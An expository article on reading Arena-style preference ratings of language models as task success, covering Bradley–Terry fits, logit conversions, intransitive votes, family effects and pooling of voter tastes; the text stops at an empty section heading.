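# Reading preference ratings of language models as task success: intransitive votes, ties, style effects and the limits of judges

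## How votes become a rating, and when a rating gap would equal a gap in task success

A language model is a program that writes answers to written requests. People can compare models by setting tasks with a known right result, such as a mathematics problem with one answer or code that must pass its tests, and measuring the share each model gets right. They can also show someone two models' answers to the same request and ask which is better. A preference leaderboard collects many such choices and computes one number per model from them, called its preference rating.

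The best-known leaderboard of this kind is Arena, a public website that began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and has also been called Chatbot Arena and LMArena. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* that by June 2026 Arena's users had submitted more than 10 million comparisons and every major AI laboratory was using it. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) call it the most influential public leaderboard in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*.

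Arena's ratings are log-odds on a different scale. For a probability p, the log-odds, or logit, is the natural logarithm of p/(1−p). It is 0 at 50%, about 1 at 73%, and grows without limit as p approaches 100%. The share of tasks that a model completes can also be expressed in logits. If one model is rated 100 points above another, converting that gap into logits and reading it as a difference in task success is sometimes fair and sometimes badly wrong. To test this, suppose model A completes 99% of its tasks correctly and model B completes 95%.

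### How Arena collects a vote

A visitor to Arena types a request of their choice and sees two answers side by side, from two models that the platform has picked. The visitor can continue the conversation before pressing one of four buttons, which *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) lists as A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. The models' names appear only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the official rankings use only votes cast before the names appear. Visitors can also choose the two models themselves, but those votes do not count.

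A vote is decisive if the voter picks one answer as better, and undecided if the voter chooses "tie" or "both are bad". In Arena's public log for 2023 and 2024, Chen and colleagues counted 18.7% ties and 17.0% "both are bad", so over a third of the votes were undecided.

The procedure does not check whether an answer is correct. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, the platform's founding paper, explain that it is hard to set one grading rubric for so many users, and that a person can say which of two answers is better without one. They also let visitors choose their own requests, to get a varied and realistic mix. As a result, each judge (here, whoever compares two answers, human or machine) applies a private standard, and many requests have no right answer. In LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early post from the research organisation that then ran the site, the topics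 of 50,000 requests ranged from role-play and story writing to programming advice. A bug fix either works or doesn't, but it is much less clear what it would mean for a model to succeed on 95% of its short stories.

Arena chooses which models voters compare. Under its policy of April 30, 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, it typically gives each publicly available model the same chance of appearing, but shows new and leading models more often. Arena lists a model once its rating has settled, which takes at least 1,000 votes and usually more.

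### From votes to ratings

Arena first used Elo, the rating system of competitive chess. After each game, the winner takes points from the loser, with more points changing hands if the result was a surprise. Elo suits players whose form changes, because recent games count more than old ones. But most language models do not change after release, and Arena has the complete record of votes, so the order of the votes need not affect the ratings. In December 2023, LMSYS replaced the running updates with a single fit to all the votes, which gave steadier ratings and better error margins.

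That fit uses the Bradley–Terry model, which is the assumption that every competitor has one strength and that the log-odds of one beating another equal the difference of their strengths. Ernst Zermelo worked it out for chess in the 1920s, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, a history that Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, recount. With strengths sA and sB in logits:

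log-odds(A beats B) = sA − sB

or, as a probability,

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(sB − sA))

The software chooses the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. With only two models, if A wins 60 of 100 decisive votes, its odds are 1.5 to 1, and the gap in strength is the natural logarithm of 1.5, or 0.41 logits. Arena also reweights the votes so that pairs it showed more often do not have more influence on the result.

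A hundred language models make 4,950 pairs, each of which could in principle have its own odds. A Bradley–Terry fit has only 99 free rating gaps to describe those odds, so it generally can't match them all. For a given set of pairings, the ratings depend only on each model's total number of wins, which Hamilton and colleagues list as one of the properties that single out the Bradley–Terry model. Two voting records with the same pairings and the same totals therefore give the same ratings, even if the individual pairs went quite differently.

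The same assumption fixes the odds between models that have never been compared directly. If A beats B at odds of 1.78 to 1 and B beats C at 3.16 to 1, then A must beat C at 1.78 × 3.16, or 5.62 to 1. Under this product rule, odds multiply along a chain and log-odds add. Bakshi and colleagues call one score per model "a strong promise" for this reason.

Logits make for untidy leaderboards (a lead of 0.06 looks like nothing), so Arena publishes its ratings on the chess scale, where 400 points mean ten-to-one odds:

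P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((RB − RA)/400))

Here RA and RB are the two ratings. *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (bryanyzhu, 2024) reproduces code from Arena's notebook that uses a scale of 400, a base of 10 and a starting rating of 1000. With this scale and base, a 400-point gap corresponds to ten-to-one odds, or ln 10 (about 2.303) logits. One logit is therefore 400/2.303, or about 173.7 rating points. Ascent Stats' *Converting Bradley-Terry model parameters to Elo ratings* uses the same conversion for sports results.

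In a post on extensions of its method, Arena says it converts coefficients to ratings by multiplying them by 400 and adding 1000, but does not mention the base of the logarithm. The formula is right for coefficients in base-10 logarithms. Multiplying natural-log coefficients by 400 makes the rating gaps 2.3 times too large.

The 1000 is arbitrary. As Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, note, the probabilities depend only on differences between strengths, so adding 50 points to every model on the board would change no prediction. Only the rating gap, the difference between two models' ratings, has a meaning, and the meaning is an expected share of votes:

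| Rating gap (points) | Gap in logits | Odds for the higher-rated model | Expected share of decisive votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50.0% |
| 10 | 0.06 | 1.06 to 1 | 51.4% |
| 50 | 0.29 | 1.33 to 1 | 57.1% |
| 100 | 0.58 | 1.78 to 1 | 64.0% |
| 173.7 | 1.00 | 2.72 to 1 | 73.1% |
| 200 | 1.15 | 3.16 to 1 | 76.0% |
| 287 | 1.65 | 5.2 to 1 | 83.9% |
| 400 | 2.30 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |

Gaps near the top of the board are usually small. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) summarises the ranking for November 16–22, 2026, in which the leader was rated 1527 and the models in places seven to ten were within 2 points of each other. A 2-point gap implies that the better model takes 50.3% of the votes. Sampling error is much larger than such a gap unless there are a great many votes. For a model with 1,000 decisive votes against opponents of about its own strength, the 95% margin of error is roughly ±22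 points, even if the opponents' ratings are known exactly.

### Task success on the same scale

A model's task-success log-odds is ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of tasks it completes correctly. For B this is ln(0.95/0.05) = ln 19 = 2.94. For A it is ln(0.99/0.01) = ln 99 = 4.60. The difference is 1.65.

A and B are 4 percentage points apart, and so are two models at 54% and 50%. But the logits of the second pair differ by only 0.16, a tenth of the difference between A and B. Near the top of the scale, the logit depends mostly on the failure rate. Out of 1,000 tasks, A fails about 10 and B about 50, and this fivefold difference is what matters to anyone who has to find and repair the failures.

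Educational testing provides a second reason to prefer logits. In the Rasch model, a standard account of test results that Hamilton and colleagues connect to Bradley–Terry, the logit of a candidate's chance of passing a test is the candidate's ability minus the test's difficulty. Suppose every task becomes harder by one logit. A's success rate falls from 99% to 97.3%, and B's falls from 95% to 87.5%. The gap between them grows from 4 percentage points to almost 10, although neither model has changed, while the gap in logits is still 1.65.

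Unlike the rating scale, the success scale has a fixed zero. A success logit of 0 means that a model completes half its tasks, whereas a rating of 1000 is meaningful only relative to another rating. Even if rating gaps matched gaps in success logits perfectly, they would not determine the success rates themselves. A gap of 1.65 logits, for example, fits success rates of 99% and 95% as well as 84% and 50%. Getting a success rate from a rating gap therefore requires knowing the success rate of at least one of the two models from another source.

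### The case in which the two gaps are equal

Under some strict assumptions, the rating gap equals the gap in log-odds of task success. The calculation below starts from those assumptions and uses no Arena votes.

Let A succeed on a task with probability pA and B with probability pB, and let the two outcomes be independent. The judge looks only at correctness. If exactly one answer is right, the judge votes for it. If both are right the judge presses "tie", and if both are wrong, "both are bad". Then drop all the undecided votes. A wins a decisive vote when A is right and B is wrong, which has probability pA(1−pB). B wins one with probability pB(1−pA). The odds that A wins are therefore

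pA(1−pB) / (pB(1−pA))

which is A's success odds, pA/(1−pA), divided by B's success odds, pB/(1−pB). Take logarithms, and the division becomes a subtraction:

log-odds(A wins) = logit(pA) − logit(pB)

The left side is the difference in strength in the Bradley–Terry model. Each language model's strength is therefore its task-success log-odds, plus the arbitrary constant. The same formula applies to any additional models, so the product rule follows.

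The mathematics is older than language models. Hamilton and colleagues derive the same expression for a sudden-death shoot-out, in which two teams each take one attempt per round until one succeeds and the other fails. Rounds that leave the teams level don't affect who wins, just as undecided votes don't affect the odds here. The software Scorio ranks models on this basis without a human judge, using a record of right and wrong answers. It counts a win when one model was right and the other wrong, and a tie when both were right or both were wrong.

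In an example of 10,000 tasks, both models in the running pair succeed on 9,405 and both fail on 5. A alone succeeds on 495, and B alone on 95. The odds in A's favor when only one model succeeds are therefore 495 to 95, or 5.21 to 1. The natural logarithm of 5.21 is 1.65 logits, or about 287 rating points. A would take 83.9% of the decisive votes.

But only 590 of the 10,000 votes (5.9%) are decisive, and only those provide evidence about which model is better. A judge this scrupulous would vote "tie" almost every time. Arena requires 1,000 votes before it lists a model. If they all came from this pair, about 59 would be decisive, and the estimate would have a margin of roughly 120 points either way. Reducing the margin to 20 points would take some 36,000 votes.

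Real voters behave differently, and simple arithmetic is enough to show it. If two models have the same success rate p and succeed independently, the share of decisive votes is 2p(1−p), which is never more than half. Yet when two versions of one model met on Arena, Bakshi and colleagues found that 44% of the votes were undecided, which leaves 56% decisive. Versions of one model should have similar success rates, and they probably fail on many of the same tasks, which ought to push the decisive share well below half. Some of those votes must have turned on something other than which answer was right. (Often there was presumably no right answer to find.)

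Independence is doubtful, since a task that is hard for one model tends to be hard for another. Suppose that 90% of the tasks are so easy that both models always succeed, and that on the other 10% A succeeds nine times in ten and B five times in ten. The overall success rates are still 99% and 95%, but A alone now succeeds on 4.5% of all tasks and B alone on 0.5%. The odds are nine to one, and the rating gap is 382 points instead of 287. The reason comes from the Rasch model, in which the difficulty of a test cancels out of the odds when exactly one of two candidates passes, leaving only the difference in ability. Easy tasks yield no decisive votes, so they don't affect the rating gap, but they do pull both overall success rates up towards 100%.

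If model A succeeds on 99% of tasks and model B on 95%, the share that only A gets right must exceed the share that only B gets right by 4 percentage points, however much their failures overlap. The share that only B gets right can be at most 1%, because A fails on only 1% of tasks. At that limit, the odds are five to one in A's favour and the rating gap is 280 points, slightly below the 287 for independent failures. As the share that only B gets right shrinks towards zero, the gap grows without bound. Since shared difficulty can lower the gap by only a few points, the votes must be the explanation if real ratings are closer together than success rates suggest. The independent case remains the baseline in what follows because it requires no information about which tasks are hard.

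### What the equality needs from the votes

Apart from independence, the derivation relies on five assumptions about models and judges, which later sections test in turn.

- Each model has one strength. A's lead of 287 points over B must come out the same whether it rests on votes between A and B or on the votes of each against some third model.
- Judges are interchangeable. If programmers lean towards one model and people who want help with a letter lean towards the other, the rating gap depends on who happened to visit the site. The same goes for replacing human voters with a language model that chooses between the answers.
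- Undecided votes carry no weight. The derivation discards them, which for the running pair means 94.1% of all votes, whereas LMSYS in 2023 counted a tie as half a win and half a loss.
- Style earns no credit. For every task on which correctness separates A from B there are sixteen on which it does not, and a judge who settles those by length or tidy formatting, where the ideal judge would press "tie", adds far more decisive votes than correctness does.
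- Judges can see who is right. People often ask a question because they do not know the answer, and a wrong answer in confident prose may look as good to them as a right one. A judge who cannot tell and picks at random pulls A's share from 83.9% towards 50%, and the rating gap shrinks with it, while both models go on completing exactly as many tasks as before.

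## Checking whether one strength per model fits human votes

Most of the evidence behind A's and B's ratings comes from votes comparing them with other models. The fit combines those votes by the product rule. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) explains that this is how Arena can compare two models that were never paired. If real votes break the product rule, A's rating lead over B depends on which other models each was paired with, and it can differ from A's lead in direct votes between the two.

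### Cycles of majorities and inconsistent margins

The product rule fails when preferences form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors: most voters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No ranking agrees with all three majorities. The rule can also fail when a ranking does agree with all three, because the size of one majority may differ from what the other two imply.

Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, set out the standard grades of transitivity. Suppose A wins at least half of its votes against B, and B wins at least half of its votes against C. Weak transitivity requires only that A win at least half against C. Moderate transitivity requires A's share against C to be at least the smaller of the other two shares, and strong transitivity requires it to be at least the larger. The Bradley–Terry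 model uses the other two shares to fix A's share against C exactly. If A takes 64% against B and B takes 76% against C, strong transitivity allows A any share of at least 76% against C, whereas Bradley–Terry allows only 84.9%. Votes can therefore support a clear ranking and still break the product rule. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of Elo*, call such games transitive but not additive.

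There is little evidence of majority cycles on Arena. *Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) used 244,978 Arena votes on 57 models to examine triples in which one model won the majority against a second, and the second against a third. A Bradley–Terry ranking preserved the order of 77.29% of these triples. Noise may explain many of the exceptions, because some models had fewer than 1,000 votes against all opponents combined, so many of the majorities must be close to coin flips. A consistency test on the same data found the contradictions statistically insignificant. The sizes of the preferences allow a more sensitive test than the majorities alone.

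### The loop test

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves that one strength per model can reproduce the odds for every pair with votes if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop. A loop is a chain of compared models that ends where it began. If each log-odds is a difference between two strengths, the strengths cancel around the loop, as in (sA − sB) + (sB − sC) + (sC − sA) = 0. Conversely, if every loop sums to zero, one model's strength can be set to zero, and any other model's strength is the sum of the log-odds along a path from it to that model. Every such path gives the same strength.

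Suppose that each pair of three models, A, B and C, receives 100 decisive votes. A beats B by 55 to 45 and C by 55 to 45, while B beats C by 73 to 27. The majority votes give a consistent order of A, B, C. The log-odds are 0.20 for A over B, 0.99 for B over C and −0.20 for C over A. They sum to 0.99, but would sum to zero if one strength per model explained the votes, so no three strengths can fit these votes exactly.

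The software still fits ratings to these votes. When the pairings are balanced, ratings depend only on total wins, and B has 118, A has 110 and C has 72. B is therefore rated highest, 19 points above A, even though A beat both B and C head to head. Xing's three-item example has log-odds in the same proportions (1 to 1 to 5), and Bertrand and colleagues found the same reversal in three-player games where the best player wins narrowly and the second-best beats the third by a wide margin.

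Any such set of log-odds splits into a part that scores can represent and a part that they can't. If every pair has the same number of votes, a model's score is its average log-odds against everyone on the board, itself included at zero. For A this is (0.20 + 0.20)/3, or 0.13, for B it is 0.26 and for C it is −0.40. Subtract the score differences from the observed log-odds and what remains is the cyclic part, which here is a third of the loop sum on each side of the triangle:

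| Pair | Votes | Log-odds | Score part | Cyclic part | Share implied by the fitted ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 55 of 100 | 0.20 | −0.13 | 0.33 | 47% |
| B over C | 73 of 100 | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 65% |
| C over A | 45 of 100 | −0.20 | −0.53 | 0.33 | 37% |

The technical name for this is a Hodge decomposition. The two parts are at right angles to each other, so their squared sizes add up to the squared size of the whole, and the cyclic share of the total measures how badly the product rule fails. In the example it is about 31%. For a hundred models, the cyclic part has 4,851 dimensions and the score part only 99, so there is a great deal of room for cycles. (A Bradley–Terry fit does not recover the score part exactly, as Okahara and colleagues point out, because it matches shares of votes and not log-odds. Here it puts B ahead by 0.11 logits instead of 0.13.)

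When the cyclic part isn't zero, ratings also depend on which models are paired. Suppose voters keep the same preferences, but the site never shows A against B. The two are then compared only through C, and A's strength minus B's is 0.20 − 0.99 = −0.79 logits, which puts B 138 points ahead. If the site never shows B against C instead, A leads B by 35 points. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity*, prove that as long as the pairings connect all the players, a unique final set of Elo ratings exists even for intransitive games, and it is the same set that a Bradley–Terry fit would find. They also prove that whenever the log-odds break the product rule, at least two schedules of pairings lead to different final ratings. Arena's reweighting of votes reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because it can't replace the missing votes between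 models that never met.

Adding near-copies of a model also changes the schedule. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) shows that Elo's prediction errors can rise quickly as clones (competitors that perform almost alike) join the pool. In the three-model example, each added clone of C means more votes that compare A and B with opponents like C, and the gap between A and B moves towards the 138 points in B's favor. This situation is plausible because laboratories release models in families.

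### Cycles in Arena votes

Votes contain random error, so loop sums are rarely exactly zero even if one strength per model is correct. In the example above, the loop sum of 0.99 has a standard error of 0.36, so it is 2.7 standard errors from zero. That would be decent evidence against one strength per model if the loop had been chosen in advance. But a hundred models form 161,700 triangles, and chance alone would put about a thousand of them at least that far from zero.

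Xing therefore tested all the loops together, on a public set of 57,477 Arena votes between 64 models. Dropping ties (31% of the votes) and every pair with fewer than 100 decisive votes left 15,001 votes across 74 pairs of 32 models. Xing measured the cyclic share of the squared log-odds, weighting each pair by its number of votes, and got 4.2%. To estimate how much of this was noise, Xing fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the data, used it to generate 2,000 artificial sets with the same number of votes per pair, and measured the cyclic share of each. The fitted model obeys the product rule, so any cycles in these sets come from chance. Their average cyclic share was 2.5%, and 5% of them exceeded 3.5%. The observed 4.2% has a p-value of 0.008.

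So the votes break the product rule, but only slightly. The best set of scores loses 0.0034 bits of information per vote, or roughly 0.0013 bits after Xing's correction for noise. Near even odds, the corrected loss corresponds to predicted shares that are off by about 2 percentage points. The most extreme triangle lay about 3 standard errors from zero, which is unremarkable among so many. Counting ties as half wins on the same pairs weakens the result to p = 0.06. The result also doesn't identify a cause. Xing suggests that voters notice some differences more easily than others, but pooling voters who want different things can also produce cycles.

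Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, reached a similar conclusion from a far larger Arena log, with 1,493,621 votes on 129 models. They tested whether extra terms improve a Bradley–Terry fit by more than chance would, and rejected the one-strength model at p = 0.001. They also rejected it for chess, tennis, Go and every other game they tried, eight datasets in all, so this result is not unique to language models.

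If one number per model is wrong, an obvious remedy is to use more numbers. Bertrand and colleagues study a rating in which each competitor has two, u and v, and

log-odds(i beats j) = u_i v_j − v_i u_j

If every v equals 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model with u as the strength. If three competitors are equally spaced on a circle of radius 1 around (0, 0), each beats the next one around the circle with 70% probability, as in rock-paper-scissors. A sum of several such terms can describe any pattern of odds. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) scores individual answers with an ordinary Bradley–Terry strength plus a separate cyclic term.

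These richer models did not predict Arena's votes better than Elo. Tang and colleagues had each rating system predict every vote from the votes before it, and measured the log loss, which is lower for better predictions and would be 0.693 if every prediction were 50%. Elo scored 0.6607. A version with vectors in place of single ratings, which can represent cycles, scored 0.6611, and a system that used each pair's own record scored 0.6619. In Hearthstone, a card game, the two flexible systems predicted better than Elo, scoring 0.6847 and 0.6853 against its 0.6898.

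Tang and colleagues attribute the success of simple ratings mainly to sparse data. A more flexible rating method has more to learn and makes more mistakes while learning it. Arena averages over 23,000 votes per model, but its 129 models form 8,256 pairs, which leaves about 180 votes per pair. A vote share estimated from 180 votes has a 95% margin of error of about 7 percentage points, several times larger than the misfit that Xing found. A search for cycles across all pairs therefore mostly finds noise. It would help to know beforehand which pairs are likely to break the rule.

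### Versions of one model

Choice theory suggests that votes between nearly identical models should be more lopsided than a single score per model implies. The economist Gérard Debreu illustrated the reasoning in 1960 with a listener choosing between recordings. Two recordings of the same piece differ in only a few details, so the better one wins more often than its general appeal would suggest. Choosing between either recording and a different kind of music is a matter of taste.

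Bakshi and colleagues tested the prediction on 1.8 million Arena votes, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. Before looking at any votes, they labeled each pair of models by its relation: versions of one model, different sizes from one generation, different generations from one laboratory, or unrelated. They then dropped the undecided votes, kept the pairs with at least 50 decisive ones, and fitted

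log-odds(i beats j) = k × (s_i − s_j)

with one value of k for each relation. This k is the decisiveness multiplier. Unrelated pairs have k = 1 as the reference, and a value above 1 means that votes are more one-sided than the gap between the scores implies.

| Relation | Pairs, 2023–24 | Multiplier, 2023–24 (95% interval) | Slope through shared opponents, 2023–24 | Multiplier, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
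| Versions of one model | 17 | 1.37 (1.20 to 1.76) | 1.28 | 1.24 |
| Sizes of one generation | 49 | 1.26 (1.14 to 1.34) | 1.23 | 1.15 |
| One laboratory, different generations | 119 | 1.12 (1.01 to 1.19) | 1.10 | 1.17 |
| Unrelated | 2,465 | 1 (reference) | 0.99 | 1 (reference) |

The multiplier acts on log-odds and not on percentages. With k = 1.37, a predicted share of 55% becomes 57%, and 70% becomes 76%.

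The column on shared opponents comes from a simpler check that needs no fitted scores. Bakshi and colleagues took pairs of models that had both met at least three of the same opponents, and used the product rule to compute the log-odds implied by each pair's results against those opponents. They compared these with the log-odds from the direct votes between the two models, which are a separate set of votes. Under Bradley–Terry, the direct log-odds should equal the implied ones on average, giving a slope of 1. The slope is 0.99 for unrelated pairs and higher for all three kinds of related pairs.

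Llama 3 70B and Llama 3 8B, a large and a small model that Meta released together, are a good example because many people compared them. The larger model won 64.7% of their 7,797 decisive votes, but the two models' results against the same other models imply only 60.3%. In rating points, the direct lead is 105 and the implied lead is 73. Sampling error on the direct share is about 1 percentage point either way, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap between the two shares.

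Arena's practices might explain the effect, though. The site shows a new model heavily after launch, often against its predecessor, and both the voters and the field of opponents change over time. Bakshi and colleagues gave each model a separate score for every week, and the multipliers barely changed (1.36, 1.23 and 1.13). Dropping each model's first four weeks raised the multiplier for versions to 1.64. Unrelated pairs that happened to launch within 14 days of each other had a multiplier of 0.99, so launching together is not enough to produce the effect. The effect also remained when each model got a separate score for each of 20 topics. Keeping undecided votes in the data does lower the multiplier for versions, to about 1.2, because related models also tie more often than unrelated ones. Voters seem either to find two near-copies equally good or to be rather sure which is better.

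The 2025 data are less convincing. They contain 135,634 votes on 53 newer models, about a thirteenth as many votes as the older log. All three multipliers are above 1, and together they differ from 1 at p = 0.004, but they no longer follow a clear order, and with the main test's 50-vote minimum each interval reaches or nearly reaches 1. The two datasets are compatible, and pooling them gives 1.35, 1.25 and 1.12. The 2025 data seem to replicate the direction of the effect reasonably well but its size only weakly. A further dataset, MultiPref, has the advantage that its researchers assigned the pairings at random. It gives 1.47 for one pair of sizes and 1.11 for two pairs from one laboratory, but the intervals are too wide to support a conclusion.

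Family labels are a crude measure of how alike two answers look, so Bakshi and colleagues also measured similarity directly. In the 2025 data, each additional standard deviation of similarity in wording multiplies decisiveness by 1.12, and family labels add almost nothing to a fit that includes wording. In the earlier data, similarity in formatting, especially in the use of lists, predicts decisiveness slightly better than similarity in wording, and the family labels still add information. Similarity of meaning is a weaker predictor in both datasets.

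### Correlated noise as the proposed cause

Bakshi and colleagues propose an explanation that goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone in 1927. Suppose a voter's impression of each answer is the model's strength plus some random noise, and the vote goes to the better impression. Noise that raises or lowers both impressions together cancels out of the comparison. If the two noises have a correlation of ρ, the noise in their difference shrinks in proportion to √(1 − ρ), and the same gap in strength decides more votes. Relative to unrelated pairs with correlation ρ₀, the multiplier is

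k = √((1 − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ))

If unrelated models have uncorrelated noise, a multiplier of 1.37 corresponds to a noise correlation of 0.47 between versions, 1.26 to 0.37 between sizes, and 1.12 to 0.20 within a laboratory. Unrelated models probably share some noise too, which would make all three correlations higher.

The same thing can happen with a judge who looks only at correctness. If B also fails half of the tasks that A fails, A's odds in the decisive votes rise from 5.2:1 to 9:1, which multiplies the log-odds by 1.33 without changing either success rate. The product rule still holds when all models share task difficulty in the Rasch sense, because each model still has one ability, but it can break when only related models share failures.

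The PRISM dataset, in which 1,396 people rated up to four answers on one screen, provides some direct evidence for correlated impressions. After removing each model's average, Bakshi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.50 between the ratings of two versions of the same model, compared with 0.14 for unrelated models. We cannot tell from Arena's votes whether the correlation arises within each voter's comparison or from differences between voters.

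### Adding a near-copy to the menu

Arena always shows two answers, whereas Luce's choice axiom, a stronger rule than the product rule, also covers choices among more than two options. It says that the odds of choosing one option over another should not depend on what else is available. The usual counterexample has travelers choosing between a car and a red bus. Adding a blue bus that is otherwise identical should take passengers mostly from the red bus and barely change the car's share.

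To test this, Bakshi and colleagues had eight models answer 200 Arena requests, then had four other language models pick the best of two or three answers 138,400 times. Some sets contained an answer, a near-copy of it and an outsider. In others, an answer from an unrelated model of similar strength replaced the near-copy. Under Luce's axiom, the odds of a judge picking the outsider over the original answer should be the same in both. They were about 10% higher with the near-copy present (a shift of 0.10 in log-odds, with an interval of 0.05 to 0.16), because the near-copy took its votes mostly from the original.

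Much of this may come from pooling different requests. If two related models do well on the same requests, pooled choices can break the axiom even when the choices on each request obey it. Within single requests, the average shift was only 0.03, with an interval that includes zero, and only two of the four judges showed a clear effect. The judges were language models; among the people in PRISM, the shift was clear for only one pair, Claude 2.0 and 2.1.

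### How much the failure matters

When Bakshi and colleagues corrected the 2023–24 ratings for family relations, the order of the leaderboard hardly changed. The average model moved 2.2 points, the largest move was 8 points, and no two versions or sizes of a model swapped places. About 89% of the votes are between unrelated models, and those votes follow the product rule well.

Predictions of individual votes barely improve either. Bakshi and colleagues compared several statistical models on held-out votes, which were not used for fitting. Plain Bradley–Terry with an allowance for ties had a log loss of about 1.05 per vote. General models with hundreds of extra parameters improved on this by at most 0.0002, and did worse on pairs absent from the fitting data. One of these was the covariance model from *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues,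 2025), which uses only the votes to estimate which language models have correlated noise. A six-parameter correction based on family relations between language models reduced the loss by about 0.001, nearly all of it by predicting ties better.

But a small average gain can hide an error that matters when comparing two related models. On held-out votes from 2023–24, the log-odds between related models were about 9% larger than plain scores implied (interval 6% to 14%). This is well below the 37% for versions, partly because it averages over all related models, most of which share only a laboratory. At a typical gap of half a logit, a 10% error moves the expected share by about one percentage point. Log loss barely changes as a result, because it is flat near even odds.

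Applying the multiplier of 1.37 to next year's models would be a mistake. When Bakshi and colleagues applied corrections from older votes unchanged to new releases, the family multipliers were too large, and they could not establish any gain in predicting who wins. For new models, the best single multiplier between members of the same family was 1.10 in the 2024 data and 1.11 (interval 0.89 to 1.28) in the 2025 data. A multiplier of 1.1 raises the expected share for a 100-point lead within a family from 64.0% to 65.3%.

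### Checking a pair with head-to-head votes

A reader interested in only one pair of models can skip the product rule and count the votes between them. If A wins w decisive votes and loses l, its direct lead is 173.7 × ln(w/l) points, and the standard error of ln(w/l) is √(1/w + 1/l). For the two Llama models, this gives a lead of 105 points with a 95% margin of 8, well above the 73 points implied by their results against shared opponents.

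Bakshi and colleagues simulated how many votes such a check needs, using the multipliers from the 2023–24 data. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error in a new model's estimated share against its older relative:

| Decisive votes | Votes against unrelated models, read through ratings | Votes between the two models |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.8 points | 4.8 points |
| 300 | 3.9 points | 2.8 points |
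| 1,000 | 3.0 points | 1.5 points |
| 3,000 | 2.7 points | 0.9 points |

About 260 decisive head-to-head votes reduce the error to 3 percentage points. Since 44% of the votes between versions are undecided, this takes roughly 460 votes in total. With votes against other models, the error never falls much below 2.5 points, however many votes there are, because the product rule is inaccurate for these pairs.

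A standard error of 3 percentage points still gives a 95% margin of about 6 points. That is enough to distinguish a 60% vote share from an even split, but a 20-point rating lead implies a share of only 52.9%. Narrowing the margin to 2 percentage points takes about 2,400 decisive votes. Even then, the lead in head-to-head votes measures what voters prefer, and it can exceed the gap in task success when related models fail on the same tasks.

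## Checking whether the rating depends on who votes and what they ask

Comparing A and B by their head-to-head votes avoids the product rule, but it still pools all voters, regardless of their tastes or what they asked.

### How consistent voters produce a cycle

The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 that a group can have cyclic preferences even when no member does. Suppose one voter ranks three models A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. The first and third voters prefer A to B, the first and second prefer B to C, and the second and third prefer C to A. These two-to-one majorities form a cycle.

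The log-odds are 0.69 for each pair in the cycle and sum to 2.08 around it. Each model wins half of its votes, so a Bradley–Terry fit rates all three equally and predicts an even split for every pair, but the actual split is 67 to 33.

Arena's votes contain few such cycles, but its voters may still disagree. If half of them rank the models A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, the two halves disagree about every pair. The votes on each pair then split evenly, so every loop sums to zero and the votes pass the loop test.

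### What pooling does to a rating gap

Differences in what people ask are the easier case. Suppose half of all requests are for code and half are for letters. A succeeds on 99% of both, while B succeeds on 99% of the letters but only 91% of the code, so their overall success rates are the usual 99% and 95%. With judges who look only at correctness, A leads by 396 points on code, 0 on letters and 287 overall. If only a fifth of the requests were for code, A would lead by 169 points overall, and if four-fifths were, by 359. Each overall gap correctly reflects task success for its own mix of requests, so a reader with a different mix needs a different number.

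Differences in taste make the rating more misleading. Suppose two groups cast 1,100 decisive votes each. One group chooses model A over model B ten to one, and the other does the reverse. Each model gets 1,100 votes, so the rating gap is zero even though every voter has a strong preference. The gap would also be zero if nobody could tell the models apart.

This matters even when the groups aren't exact opposites. If one group favors A by 3.65 logits and the other favors B by 0.35, A's average lead is 1.65 logits, or 287 points. A takes 97.5% of the first group's votes and 41.3% of the second's, for a pooled share of 69.4%, which is a lead of only 142 points. The pooled lead is smaller because vote share levels off near 100%. Being two logits above the average lead raises A's share in the first group by 14 percentage points, while being two logits below it lowers A's share in the second by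 43.

Taste can cause compression, meaning rating gaps smaller than the gaps in task-success log-odds, even when every voter recognizes the correct answer and puts correctness first. Of the 10,000 tasks in the running example, correctness separates A from B on 590, and A wins 495 of those. Suppose the voters decide the other 9,410 by taste and split evenly between A's style and B's. A then wins 5,200 votes to 4,800, a lead of 14 rating points, compared with 287 under the ideal judge.

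Pooling also affects the order of the models. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) note in *Differential Voting* that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to votes from people with different tastes behaves much like a Borda count, an election rule that gives a candidate one point for each rival ranked below it on each ballot. These differences can therefore produce the reversal in the earlier loop example, where B was rated above A despite losing to it head to head.

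### Arena votes by language and task

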